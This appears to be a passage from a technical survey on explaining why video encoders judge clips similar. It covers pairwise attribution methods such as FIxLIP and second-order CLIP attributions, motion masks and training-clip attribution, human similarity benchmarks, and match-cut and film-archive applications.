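DANCE relies on poses, so it is limited to human movement, and 2D poses change with the camera's viewpoint. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) works without poses. It samples one frame from each segment of a video, scores each frame for named concepts, and relates the scores over time. In principle, it could distinguish a door opening from a door closing by the order of "closed door" and "open door", but it would miss movement that isn't visible in single frames.

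### From a motion word to the moving region

With text-to-video generators, researchers can start from a name and look for the matching features. *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. Given a word such as "walking", the method maps where and when the movement happens. It also works on existing videos, to which the researchers first add noise.

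1. In each frame, find the patch that responds most strongly to the word.
2. Compare that patch's vector with those of the other patches. Similar patches become bright on the map.
3. For motion words, use only the five attention heads in each selected layer whose vectors differ most from frame to frame, relative to their variation within a frame.

Across a sample of attention heads, this measure of difference between frames correlated at 0.60 with how well the heads' maps located motion. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) likewise found that heads linking different frames follow real movement better than heads that work within a frame.

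Jun and colleagues tested the maps on 504 real videos with 150 motion words. OpenAI's o3-pro, a language model, scored the maps against written criteria. On the larger CogVideoX model, the maps averaged 0.62, compared with 0.45 for the best earlier method. For timing alone, the scores were 0.48 and 0.32, so finding when something moves is still harder than finding what moves.

Vectors can differ between frames for reasons other than the named movement, such as a flashing light or a moving camera. Jun and colleagues excluded clips with camera movement from the main test, so it provides little evidence about whether the selected heads can distinguish a walking person from a camera pan. The method also depends on the generator's text input, and it has no direct equivalent for V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE.

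## Explaining why two particular clips matched

Someone who searches with one clip and gets another back may want to know which parts of the two clips produced the match. A classifier's label is usually explained with a heat map, which colours each part of a clip by how much it contributed to the label. *READ* (2026), for example, computes one map over a clip's space and time, and its map for "open a champagne bottle" stays mostly on the bottle. A heat map over one clip can't explain a match, because the match score depends on both clips.

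### Every term belongs to a pair

Suppose an encoder averages its tokens to make an embedding. If clip A has tokens $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and clip B has tokens $b_1,\dots,b_M$, the dot product of their embeddings is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j b_j\Big) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_i\sum_j a_i\cdot b_j.$$

Every term on the right contains one token from each clip, so no token adds anything by itself. Cosine similarity divides the total by the lengths of the two embeddings, which rescales all the terms by the same factor.

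For example, let each token have two numbers, one for rolling motion and one for grass. The query clip has a ball token (2, 0) and a grass token (0, 2). Clip 1 has a wheel token (2, 0) and a lawn token (0, 2). Clip 2 has two identical tokens (1, 1), each from a patch showing something rolling on grass. The table gives the dot products.

| Query token | Clip 1, wheel | Clip 1, lawn | Total | Clip 2, first token | Clip 2, second token | Total |
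|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Grass | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both clips have a cosine of 1 with the query. A heat map over the query would use the totals, which are the same for both clips, so it would give the ball and the grass equal credit in both cases. Only the separate products show that the ball matched the wheel in clip 1 and matched both tokens equally in clip 2. Contributions can also cancel in a total, so a token that contributes +4 when paired with one token and −4 when paired with another has a total of zero and looks irrelevant.

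A map over one item can still help explain why it ranked above another particular result. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two matching photographs of guitar players. The ordinary map highlights the guitar. A map that compares the match with the second-best result, a picture of a guitar, highlights the player instead. In a video search, the second-best result might show the same room with a different movement, and a map of this kind could show what decided the ranking.

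### Dividing the credit

Most encoders do more than average their tokens, so their similarity scores don't split neatly into products. Hamilton and colleagues divide the credit for a score using a rule from game theory, treating the parts of both images as players and the similarity score as their joint payoff. For any set of parts $S$, $v(S)$ is the similarity when those parts stay visible and a neutral background replaces the rest.

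The Shapley value of a part is the average amount by which revealing it raises $v$, over all the orders in which one could reveal the parts. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The credit doesn't depend on how the parts are labelled.
- A part that never changes the score gets no credit.
- If two scores are added together, so are the credits.
- The credits sum to the whole change in the score.

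An extension called the Shapley–Taylor index gives credit to pairs. It is based on the difference

$$v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is the effect of revealing $i$ and $j$ together beyond their separate effects. The index averages such differences over different sets of other visible parts.

Hamilton and colleagues proved that for a dot product of averaged tokens, the credit for a pair is $(a_i - r_a)\cdot(b_j - r_b)/NM$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the background tokens. With a background of zeros, this is the pair's term in the expansion above. The proof doesn't cover cosine similarity, because hiding a part also changes the length of the embedding. When the proof doesn't apply, they estimate the credits from randomly masked images.

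The researchers tested the method on photographs from the Pascal VOC collection. They chose an object in the query and used the pair credits to find the corresponding region in the retrieved photograph. They then hid everything else in both photographs and measured the remaining similarity. Their masking method scored between 0.54 and 0.77 on four networks, 0.03 to 0.06 higher than an older method adapted to pairs.

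### Working back through the encoder

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) use derivatives instead of masks in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*. Their method works for any two differentiable encoders $g$ and $h$ whose score is $f(a,b) = g(a)\cdot h(b)$.

1. Choose a neutral reference for each input, such as a black image $r_a$ and a caption of blank tokens $r_b$.
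2. Move from the reference to the real input in 50 small steps. At each step, measure how sensitive each number $k$ of the embedding is to each feature $i$ of the input, and average the results. This gives a matrix $J^a$ for the image and $J^b$ for the caption.
3. For each pair of features, calculate
$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j.$$
4. Add up the results for all the features of each token, which leaves one number for each pair of an image patch and a word.

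The values for all the pairs add up to $f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps. If the references $r_a$ and $r_b$ have almost no similarity to anything, the sum is close to the score $f(a,b)$. A user can select a phrase to see which regions it matched, or a region to see which words it matched.

Moeller and colleagues tested this on CLIP with photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects. For each object named in the caption, they checked whether the patch with the highest credit fell inside its box. It did for 79.0% of objects with their method and 54.6% with the best competing one. The simple expansion, which multiplies the tokens directly, gave 38.1%, so it is a poor guide to CLIP, whose image embedding isn't an average of its patches.

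A pair can also count against a match. In photographs of two different objects, a word paired with its own object received positive credit 97.1% of the time, and a word paired with the other object received negative credit 65.6% of the time. About half of the worst failures were in scenes whose contents usually appear together, such as baseball fields and bathrooms.

A miss in this test doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. If CLIP matches the word "racket" partly by the tennis court, a faithful explanation should highlight the court. Deletion tests avoid this problem because they use the model's score, not human boxes. When Moeller and colleagues removed patches in order of the credit their method assigned, CLIP's score fell much faster than with a random order. None of the four competing methods clearly beat a random order.

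### FIxLIP

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, returned to masking with a method called FIxLIP, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It hides random tokens in the image and the caption, records the similarity each time and fits the scores with

$$\hat{s}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}.$$

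Here $M$ is the set of visible tokens, $e_i$ is the effect of one token, and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of a pair. These include pairs from the same image or caption, which Moeller and colleagues leave out. Each token stays visible with a chosen probability $p$, and a high $p$ keeps the masked images closer to ordinary ones.

Because the two encoders run separately, FIxLIP can score all one million pairings of 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions with only 2,000 encoder runs. The same saving would apply to comparing two clips.

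In a harder version of the pointing test, Baniecki and colleagues joined four photographs into one image, paired it with a text naming one to four of the objects shown, and measured how much of the credit had the right sign. Credit should be positive between a word and the photograph of the object it names, and negative elsewhere. Credit assigned at random would score 0.25.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 4 objects |
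|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, single tokens | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values, single tokens | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues, pairs | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with $p = 0.7$, pairs | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

With four objects, the single-token methods are not far above chance, because they can't show which word goes with which photograph.

The other main test was insertion and deletion. For every possible number of visible tokens, the researchers use the explanation to predict which set of tokens should score highest and which lowest, then run the model on both. The gap between the two scores was larger for FIxLIP than for Moeller and colleagues' method, the reverse of their order in the table for two and four objects. Baniecki and colleagues think Moeller's method does worse here because it omits the effects of single tokens and of pairs within one input. The test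 also suits FIxLIP, which is fitted to scores from inputs masked in much the same way.

Pair credits can reveal when a match is right for the wrong reason. In one example, the strongest pair linked the word "doll" to an image patch containing the printed word "dollar".

### Two and a half million pairs

All these tests used photographs and captions, and nobody seems to have published a similar test on pairs of videos. One obstacle is the number of token pairs. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens form 5,880 pairs. A clip with eight time steps of 196 patches has 1,568 tokens, so two such clips form 2,458,624 pairs, about 418 times as many.

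If the embedding is a plain average, a computer can easily calculate all these products. Fitting them from masked clips is harder. Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million scores for each FIxLIP explanation, which is fewer than the number of pairs here, and found that explanations became less faithful as the number of tokens grew. Millions of credits are also too many for a person to read. A verbal list of shared concepts would be far shorter, but it might not reflect the model's calculation.

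There are several ways to shrink the table, and each loses something.

| Method | Pairs left | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all positions within each time step | 64 | Where the matching parts are |
| Add up all time steps at each position | 38,416 | When they match, and in what order |
| Follow a dozen regions through each clip | 144 | Detail within regions, and anything that fills the frame, such as a pan |
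| Keep the 72 tokens with the largest single effects | 2,556 | Tokens that matter only in combination |
| Merge patches that stay the same, if three quarters do | 290,521 | Slow or slight movement |

Adding up credits keeps the total correct, but positive and negative credits can cancel out. Keeping 72 tokens is one of FIxLIP's own shortcuts, and its count includes pairs within one input. This shortcut could drop the earlier token with credits of +4 and −4. To decide which tokens to merge, one could use the measure in *FrameFusion* (2025), a method for reducing the number of tokens in video-language models. It compares each token with the one at the same place in the preceding frame. This would work well for a fixed camera but badly for a moving one, because the movement changes almost every patch.

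Another option is to build the pairs into the score. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, describe text search systems that keep one vector per token, find the best partner for each query token and add up the results:

$$s(A,B) = \sum_i \max_j\; a_i\cdot b_j.$$

For two clips, this leaves 1,568 pairs, which account for the whole score. But the system has to store 1,568 vectors for every clip, and the pairs explain only its own matches, not those of an encoder that compares single embeddings.

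Motion adds a difficulty that none of these methods removes. One patch of a frame can show where a ball is, but showing that the ball moved takes at least two patches from different frames. If two clips match because a ball rolls to the right in both, the match depends on at least four patches, two from each clip. There are about 1.5 trillion such combinations, and a method that credits only pairs of patches has to divide the effect of each combination among pairs.

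Using tokens from later in the network avoids this, because each token can already carry information about movement. But the token over the ball then also contains information from other places and times. Moeller et al. and Opitz et al. both warn that such tokens are no longer strictly tied to the input at their position. A large credit for the ball's token therefore doesn't prove that the evidence came from the ball. Naming the token's sparse features wouldn't solve this either.

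### Where and when in a single clip

Earlier methods for explaining how a model classified a single clip, such as the one in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020), learn one mask over space and time, so a highlighted region could matter for what it shows or for how it moves. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) separates these two kinds of evidence by learning two masks for each clip, without changing the classifier.

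The appearance mask keeps some pixels sharp and blurs the rest. The motion mask keeps some of eight frames and replaces each of the others with a copy of the nearest kept frame, which stops the movement there. The method adjusts both masks together over 500 steps to keep the classifier confident with as little of the clip as possible. For classifiers that predict a verb and a noun separately, it uses confidence in the noun to adjust the appearance mask and confidence in the verb to adjust the motion mask. On a clip classified as "pour water", the motion mask kept the two frames in which a hand works the tap above a pot.

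Vasu and colleagues tested the masks on 400 clips from EGTEA Gaze+, a collection of kitchen videos filmed by the people cooking. The motion masks selected 37.9% of the frames on average. When the researchers removed those frames, the classifier predicted a different verb for 82% of clips, compared with 12% for the 2020 method with a frame mask added. The results were much weaker on Something-Something V2, whose labels don't separate verbs from nouns. There, the classifier kept its original answer for only 13% of clips when given just the selected frames.

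The masks also separate motion from appearance less cleanly than their names suggest. Typically, the noun influenced the motion mask 1.23 times as strongly as the verb did, and the verb influenced the appearance mask 0.85 times as strongly as the noun. A frame can also be in the motion mask because of what it shows, such as a hand touching a tap.

In a separate set of 200 kitchen clips, Vasu and colleagues looked for verbs that the classifier identified with high confidence from few frames. For "wash", the motion mask kept an average of only 0.8 frames out of eight, yet the classifier's confidence averaged about 90%. This suggests that the classifier recognises washing from the sink and running water, without the movement of the hands.

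Vasu and colleagues treat this shortcut as a hypothesis, because the mask alone doesn't establish that the classifier uses it. They propose testing this by repeating the most informative frame for the whole clip. If the classifier relies on appearance, its confidence in "wash" should barely change, while its confidence in an action that depends on motion should fall. A second test would keep the appearance and change the motion.

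The average also calls for caution because it comes from only five clips. Those clips kept four frames between them, so at least one had an empty mask and kept none. The paper's formula still fills each position in such a clip with a nearby frame. Different positions can get different frames, so some movement could survive.

Freezing clips could also help to explain a match. Let $A_0$ and $B_0$ be versions of clips A and B that repeat one frame throughout, and let $s$ be the similarity score. The difference

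$$s(A,B) - s(A_0,B) - s(A,B_0) + s(A_0,B_0)$$

estimates how much of the score requires movement in both clips. It has the same form as the starting point of Moeller and colleagues' method, with frozen clips as the references. In the three-axis example with weights (1, 2, 1), freezing sets the first number to zero. For two filmed clips of walking dogs, the dot products give 6 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 1, which is exactly what motion contributes.

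Comparing frozen versions of the two clips would mean running only two extra clips through the encoder for each match, but it wouldn't show where the movement is. It could also overstate the role of motion if the encoder represents stillness as a feature, because the two frozen clips would then resemble each other. Nobody seems to have tried this on real matches.

### Tracing motion to training clips

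We can also explain a model's behaviour by looking for the training data behind it. *Motion Attribution for Video Generation* (Wu, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) introduces Motive, a method for doing this with video generators. Given a clip with a certain movement, Motive ranks training clips by how much they should help the generator produce that kind of movement.

1. A tracking program measures how far each pixel moves, and Motive scales the results to weights between 0 and 1.
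2. The generator tries to remove noise from the clip. Motive multiplies its error at each place by the weight there, so errors in still regions count for little.
3. Motive calculates the gradient of this weighted error, which gives the direction in which each of the model's 1.4 billion parameters should change to reduce it. It then compresses the gradient to 512 numbers.
4. It repeats this for every training clip and ranks the clips by the cosine between their gradients and that of the query.

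A high cosine means that training on the clip would change the generator in much the same direction as training on the query. So Motive explains the generator's motion with another cosine between long vectors, whose individual numbers don't correspond to named features either.

To test the rankings, Wu and colleagues used 50 query clips covering ten types of movement, such as bouncing and rolling. They fine-tuned a generator on the highest-ranked tenth of 10,000 training clips and asked 17 people to compare its videos with those from other versions of the generator.

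| Motive compared with | Preferred Motive (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred the other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.1 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
| Fine-tuning on random clips | 58.9 | 12.1 | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuning on all the clips | 53.1 | 14.8 | 32.1 |
| Motive without motion weights | 46.9 | 20.0 | 33.1 |

The 74.1% includes the benefit of fine-tuning itself, with or without the motion weights. The last row is the best evidence about the weights because the two versions differ only in whether they use them. Excluding ties, people preferred the version with the weights 59% of the time, a much smaller advantage.

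Wu and colleagues also checked for simpler explanations of the rankings. Clips in the top tenth had only 4.3% more movement on average than those in the bottom tenth, so Motive doesn't just choose clips with a lot of movement. Clip length was a more serious problem, since the scores had a correlation of 0.78 with it before the researchers standardised the number of frames. Standardising roughly halved that correlation. The shortcuts that make Motive practical to run also make it somewhat less accurate. The compressed gradients had a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the full ones, and using one noise level instead of ten gave a correlation of 0.66. Motive can also still give too much weight to camera movement.

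A clip's influence on a generator differs from its similarity to another clip in an encoder. Motive ranked some cartoons low because their simplified movement didn't help the generator produce realistic motion, but an encoder that ignores rendering might well match a cartoon of a rolling ball to a film of one. Influential clips also don't have to show the same movement as the query. Between 44% and 46% of the most influential clips for bouncing were also among the most influential for floating.

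To trace an encoder's match to its training data, one would need to start from the match itself. If $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights and $L(x_n)$ for its training loss on clip $x_n$, a simple estimate of that clip's influence on the match between A and B is

$$-\nabla_\theta \cos\big(e(A), e(B)\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(x_n).$$

A positive value means that a small training step on $x_n$ would bring the two embeddings closer. Motive doesn't calculate this quantity, so its rankings can't show which training clips led V-JEPA 2 to match one walk with another.

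## Human judges and film editors compared with the models

Attribution divides up a model's score, but it can't show whether a person would have called the two clips alike. To find out, researchers compare people's judgements with the models' cosine similarities. The results depend heavily on what they ask people to compare.

### Picking the odd one out

In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2026) collected 49,484 judgements from 245 people about 250 three-second clips. Each clip showed two people doing something ordinary, such as laughing, drumming or fishing. In each trial, a participant watched three clips and picked the odd one out. The human similarity of two clips is the share of trials containing both in which participants picked the third clip.

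To score an encoder, Garcia and Isik calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of 50 held-out clips, correlated the encoder's ranking of the pairs with the human ranking, and squared the result to get R². They also counted how often the encoder picked the same odd one out as the participant, which guessing would achieve 33% of the time. For comparison, they ran written captions of the clips through 22 text encoders, and MPNet did best. The table includes results after fine-tuning, described below.

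| Model | R² | R² after fine-tuning | Same odd one out (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, on captions | 0.134 | – | 70.4 | – |
| CLIP, averaged over frames | 0.127 | 0.156 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| X3D-M | 0.124 | – | 68.5 | – |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 | 63.6 | 74.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 | 60.1 | 71.7 |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 | 66.8 | 64.6 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, small version | 0.058 | 0.165 | 63.9 | 70.7 |

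The best caption encoder, MPNet, and the best vision encoders matched people about equally well, while V-JEPA and VideoMAE did much worse. MPNet scored higher than all 14 vision encoders, but it beat CLIP by only one percentage point, or about four of the 368 test trials. None of the other 21 text encoders beat CLIP.

The task also suited captions, because the participants and the caption writers were both attending to semantic content. Garcia and Isik told participants to "focus on what the people are doing and choose the odd-one-out". The caption writers, in an earlier study, had instructions to describe the actions and interactions in one sentence. Two clips of people dancing would belong together under the participants' instruction even if one was a waltz and the other a breakdance, or if one was in black and white. An encoder that scores badly on this task could therefore still be good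 at matching movement.

### Training on human judgements

Garcia and Isik then fine-tuned five of the encoders on the judgements for the other 200 clips, changing less than 2% of each model's parameters. Let $d(i,j)$ be 1 minus the cosine between clips $i$ and $j$. For a trial in which the participant kept $i$ and $j$ together and rejected $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{0,\ d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\}.$$

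The first loss corrects single trials, and falls to zero once the rejected clip is at least 0.2 farther from $i$ than the accepted one. The second loss adjusts the overall arrangement. It is computed on 24 clips at a time and decreases as the model's distances correlate more strongly with the human ones. With V-JEPA 2.1, using both losses gave an R² of 0.165 on the held-out clips, compared with 0.158 for the first alone and 0.131 for the second alone.

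Four of the five encoders ended up with a higher R² than MPNet. The improvement was less uniform on single trials, where CLIP and VideoMAE agreed with people slightly less often than before.

As a control, Garcia and Isik trained V-JEPA 2.1 to copy MPNet's similarities instead of people's. That raised its R² from 0.058 to 0.123, about three fifths of the gain from training on people's similarities. So most, but not all, of what the model learned from people was also available from captions. The rest could be movement, facial expression or anything else people notice but don't write in captions.

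Another test suggests that movement is part of it. In the PHASE dataset, plain geometric shapes move around a flat world as if helping, chasing or obstructing each other. A probe was used to classify these interactions as friendly, neutral or hostile, and it was right 55% of the time with the original V-JEPA 2.1 and 81% with the fine-tuned version. The clips contain no faces and almost no scenery, so the probe had to rely mostly on where the shapes were and how they moved.

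The best model, V-JEPA 2, has an R² of 0.172, but noise in the human judgements limits how high any model could score. The 368 test trials cover 637 pairs of clips, so each pair appeared fewer than two times on average. Garcia and Isik estimate a ceiling of 0.213 by splitting the votes in half and checking how well one half predicts the other, which would put V-JEPA 2 at 81% of the maximum. This ceiling is too low for a model, because it estimates how well a second, equally noisy set of votes would do, and a model has no voting noise of its own. By the standard formula for test reliability, a perfect model could reach about √0.213, or 0.46, which would put V-JEPA 2 at a little over a third of the maximum.

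### One rating for each concept

For ConViS-Bench, Liberatori and colleagues asked 147 people to compare 610 pairs of videos and rate each pair from 1 to 5 on five concepts: the main action, the main subjects, the main objects, the location and the order of actions. Each pair received about six sets of ratings. Because people rated each concept separately, the researchers didn't have to choose a single instruction for comparing the videos.

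An encoder produces only one cosine similarity for each pair, but we can check which of the five ratings it correlates with most. The table gives these rank correlations, multiplied by 100. The figures for VideoMAE v2 and V-JEPA 2.1 come from *Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning* (Pallotta, Raoufi and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Action | Subjects | Objects | Location | Order |
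|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 13.0 | 23.1 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| VideoMAE v2 | 47.0 | 44.6 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 24.0 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 49.3 | 24.3 |
| DINOv2 | 33.3 | 40.9 | 37.4 | 57.4 | 34.6 |
| Generated captions, compared as text | 52.1 | 45.5 | 55.1 | 28.4 | 49.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, asked about each concept | 51.8 | 48.4 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 41.0 |

V-JEPA 2.1's cosine similarity follows people's ratings of location about twice as closely as their ratings of action. A high score is therefore better evidence that two videos show similar places than that the people in them are doing similar things. Caption similarity follows the action ratings more closely than the location ratings. For VideoMAE v2, neither rating is clearly the closer match, and its results differ so much from VideoMAE's that we can't assume findings about one version of an encoder apply to the next.

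The way Liberatori and colleagues chose the pairs may exaggerate the contrast between visual encoders and captions. They picked pairs with either a high DINOv2 cosine or similar written descriptions, but not both. The collection therefore has unusually many pairs that look alike but have different descriptions, or the reverse.

Disagreement between raters isn't enough to explain the models' low scores. Agreement on single ratings was low, between 0.24 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But averaging over six raters gives a much higher estimated reliability of around 0.7, so models could score well above those in the table.

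Pallotta and colleagues improved the agreement with people without using any human ratings. They had a video generator make three versions each of 100 everyday scenes and 100 specialised ones, such as surgery or microscopy, and the everyday versions tended to resemble each other more. They then learned a weight for each number in the embedding, so that the cosine would be high between versions of an everyday scene and low between versions of a specialised one. Removing the numbers with low weights left only 32% of V-JEPA 2.1's embedding and raised the average correlation with people from 31.1 to 35.4. The correlation for location was still the highest, though, so this kind of pruning doesn't make V-JEPA 2.1 match by action.

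None of the five concepts is motion in the sense used here. The order of actions comes closest, but people's ratings of it correlated at more than 0.8 with their ratings of the main action. LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that accepts video, reached a correlation of 41.0 on order with 16 frames from each video, and still reached 25.8 with only one. Visual style is also missing from the list, though point of view and lighting were among the concepts that raters most often added themselves.

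### Whether a concept score is an explanation

Concept scores explain the total similarity score they add up to, and users can reweight them, so they have some practical value. When Liberatori and colleagues asked models to pick the most similar of four videos on a single concept, LLaVA-OneVision's top choices were relevant 68.7% of the time for location and 54.8% for action, compared with about 35% for random choices.

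The individual scores come without explanations because the prompt requires the language model to output only a number. A 5 for location is therefore as hard to interpret as a cosine similarity. The model might have recognised a beach, or it might have responded to pale colours in the lower half of the frame. One could check by filming the same exercise in a different place. The location score should fall and the action score should stay the same.

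Concept scores also can't explain a match made by a different model. V-JEPA 2.1 and LLaVA-OneVision may both rate two beach videos as similar for unrelated reasons. The correlations in the table describe what V-JEPA 2.1 tends to follow over hundreds of pairs, but any single match could be an exception.

### Match cuts at Netflix

Film editors often want two shots that are similar in form but differ in most other ways. A match cut joins shots with similar framing, composition or action so that the change of scene feels continuous. The best-known example is in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which cuts from a bone spinning in the air to a spacecraft. Finding such pairs by eye is slow because a film with 2,000 shots has about two million possible pairs.

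Chen, Ziai and colleagues (2022), in *Match Cutting*, described a system that Netflix built to shorten the search:

1. Split the film into shots.
2. Remove near-duplicates by comparing the middle frames, so that two takes of the same close-up don't fill the results.
3. Turn each shot into an embedding or some other set of numbers.
4. Score every remaining pair.
5. Give the editor the best pairs, for example the top 50.

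The second step exists because the most similar shots don't make the best match cut. The framing rules that Netflix's editors wrote require the characters to have the same scale and a similar pose, but they also exclude shots that are too much alike. The same person can appear in both shots only if something else has changed, such as the clothes or the time of day.

To build a labelled dataset for training and testing the system, Chen and colleagues took 100 films and used simple scores to find promising pairs of shots. For framing, the main score was the overlap between the silhouettes of the people in each shot's middle frame. For motion, they averaged the optical flow over each shot and took the cosine between the two averages. Three professional editors then judged each pair, labelling 9,985 pairs for framing and 9,320 for motion. At least two of the three editors called the pair a match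 in 8.7% of the framing pairs and 9.9% of the motion pairs.

All three specialists agreed on 84% of the framing pairs and 75% of the motion pairs. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because nearly all the pairs were non-matches. Three people who each rejected 88% of pairs at random would agree on 68%. Their agreement on motion was not far above that, so "moves in a similar way" is a loose criterion even for specialists.

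The flow score separates a clip from its reversal better than SemanticMoments on DINOv2, which gives the two a cosine of 1. Reversing a shot flips the direction of its flow, so the flow score's cosine would be close to −1. But the editors' rules also accept an action and a reaction that move in opposite directions, and the flow score would rank such pairs at the bottom. Averaging is also a problem, because a camera that pans left and then back has an average flow near zero, much like a camera that never moved. Chen and colleagues found that the score mostly picked up similar camera movement, because the background usually fills more of the frame than the subject.

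They then trained a small network on the editors' labels to increase the cosine similarity between matching shots, starting from the embeddings of several existing encoders. The table gives the average precision on 20 films not used in training. A score of 1 would mean that every match ranked above every non-match.

| Method | Framing | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Silhouettes, compared person by person | 0.25 | – |
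| Optical flow, older algorithm | – | 0.16 |
| Optical flow, neural network | – | 0.13 |
| EfficientNet-B7, images | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| CLIP, images | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Video Swin, video | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| R(2+1)D, video | 0.26 | 0.22 |

EfficientNet-B7, trained to classify objects in photographs, was the best encoder for matching framing but hardly better than chance for motion. R(2+1)D, trained to classify actions in Kinetics videos, was the best for motion but the weakest of these four encoders for framing. An editor who wants to match cuts on both framing and motion therefore needs two encoders, or one with adjustable weights.

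Motion remained much the harder of the two. The scores also don't cover matches that the simple scores missed, because editors never saw those pairs. In the framing set, for example, the simple scores would miss a match between a spinning bone and a spacecraft because neither clip shows people.

### How editors used the shortlists

Chen and colleagues report that Netflix's editors used the system to make trailers and other promotional videos. They don't say how many of the 50 suggestions editors usually kept, or how much time the suggestions saved. According to No Film School's *Why Netflix Is Using Machine Learning To Train AI*, the original aim seems to have been to cut trailers faster.

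In *Automated for the People*, the film scholar Gerald Sim (2024) doubts that a tool that ranks possible match cuts would help with feature films. He argues that directors plan, storyboard and shoot the most meaningful match cuts long before editing begins, so a ranked list would usually come too late. He thinks the tool would be more valuable to artists who make collages from found footage, since they can't plan the shots and currently have to ask for suggestions on social media.

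Sim also objects to the engineers' decision to treat a match between one character's face and the back of another's head as an error. They did so because the poses differ even though the silhouettes match, but an editor might want that cut. The dataset's labels therefore reflect one team's rules for what counts as a match, and a model trained on them learns those rules along with whatever preferences editors share.

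Fedorishin, Lu and colleagues later extended the idea to sound. In *Audio Match Cutting*, they look for pairs of shots whose sounds can merge into one another, using an audio embedding that needs no labels. In the Netflix experiments, sound alone had predicted both kinds of visual match poorly.

### Browsing an archive without words

Archives want matches by form for a different reason. Their catalogues record who made a film, when, and what it shows, but rarely how it looks. When the director Wes Anderson was choosing objects for an exhibition at a Vienna museum, he asked the staff for a list of everything green, but their database had no such category. Masson, Olesen and colleagues tell this story in *Exploring Digitised Moving Image Collections* to introduce the Sensory Moving Image Archive (SEMIA). The project ran until January 2020 and used footage from Eye Filmmuseum in Amsterdam and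 the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision.

They objected to catalogue words because someone else's interpretation of a film then determines what a user can find. They wanted artists and historians to come across connections that no cataloguer had thought of, and to work out for themselves what they meant. So they divided about 7,000 videos into more than 100,000 shots and described each shot in four ways.

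| Property | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Colour | How much of each colour appears, wherever it is in the frame |
| Shape | Activity in an object-recognition network, just below the layers that name objects |
| Clutter | One number for how busy the picture is |
| Movement | The direction and speed of optical flow in each cell of a 3 × 3 grid |

A user can start from any shot and see its nearest neighbours in each of the four spaces. A desert resembles a beach in colour but not in movement, while a field of grass moves like a beach but has quite different colours. Because the user picks the space, they already know part of why two shots match.

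Masson and colleagues' descriptor contains only optical flow, but they still had to guess why it matched two shots. One query was a shot of a mushroom, and its matches by movement included a man standing up. They presume that both drift sideways across the frame, but write that they would have to look more closely to be sure.

The matches also still reflected subject matter. Leaves swaying in the wind move so distinctively that the clips closest to them in movement also tend to be full of leaves, and the clips closest to a nature shot in colour are often other nature shots. Masson and colleagues concluded that one can reduce such semantic matches but never remove them entirely. The remaining matches aren't mistakes, because leaves do move alike, so matching by form gives the same result as matching by content.

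### The Film Catcher

Some of SEMIA's ideas went into the Film Catcher, a room of screens that Eye Filmmuseum opened in 2022. As Olesen (2025) describes in *Sensing Film Archival Data*, visitors choose one of 30 categories on a tablet and swipe it towards the wall, which fills with matching clips from about 1,000 films. They can then "catch" a clip to see its catalogue record and play the whole film. In the orange category, a family drama about a boy who dreams of playing football for the Netherlands appears beside an abstract experimental film.

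Five of the categories are colours and one is the circle. Most of the others are words that a cataloguer might have used, such as umbrella, hat, beach and aviation. Dance and cycling are activities, but no category describes a kind of movement, such as spinning or drifting to the left. The project began by avoiding words, but the installation it led to mostly depends on them. An advantage of words is that visitors can immediately see why two clips are on the same wall.

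Olesen, who also worked on SEMIA, acknowledges that this approach can seem crude because it reduces perception to categories a computer can check and treats sight separately from the other senses. He still thinks the installation lets people make sense of old films on their own terms, but he reports no study of how visitors interpreted the matches.

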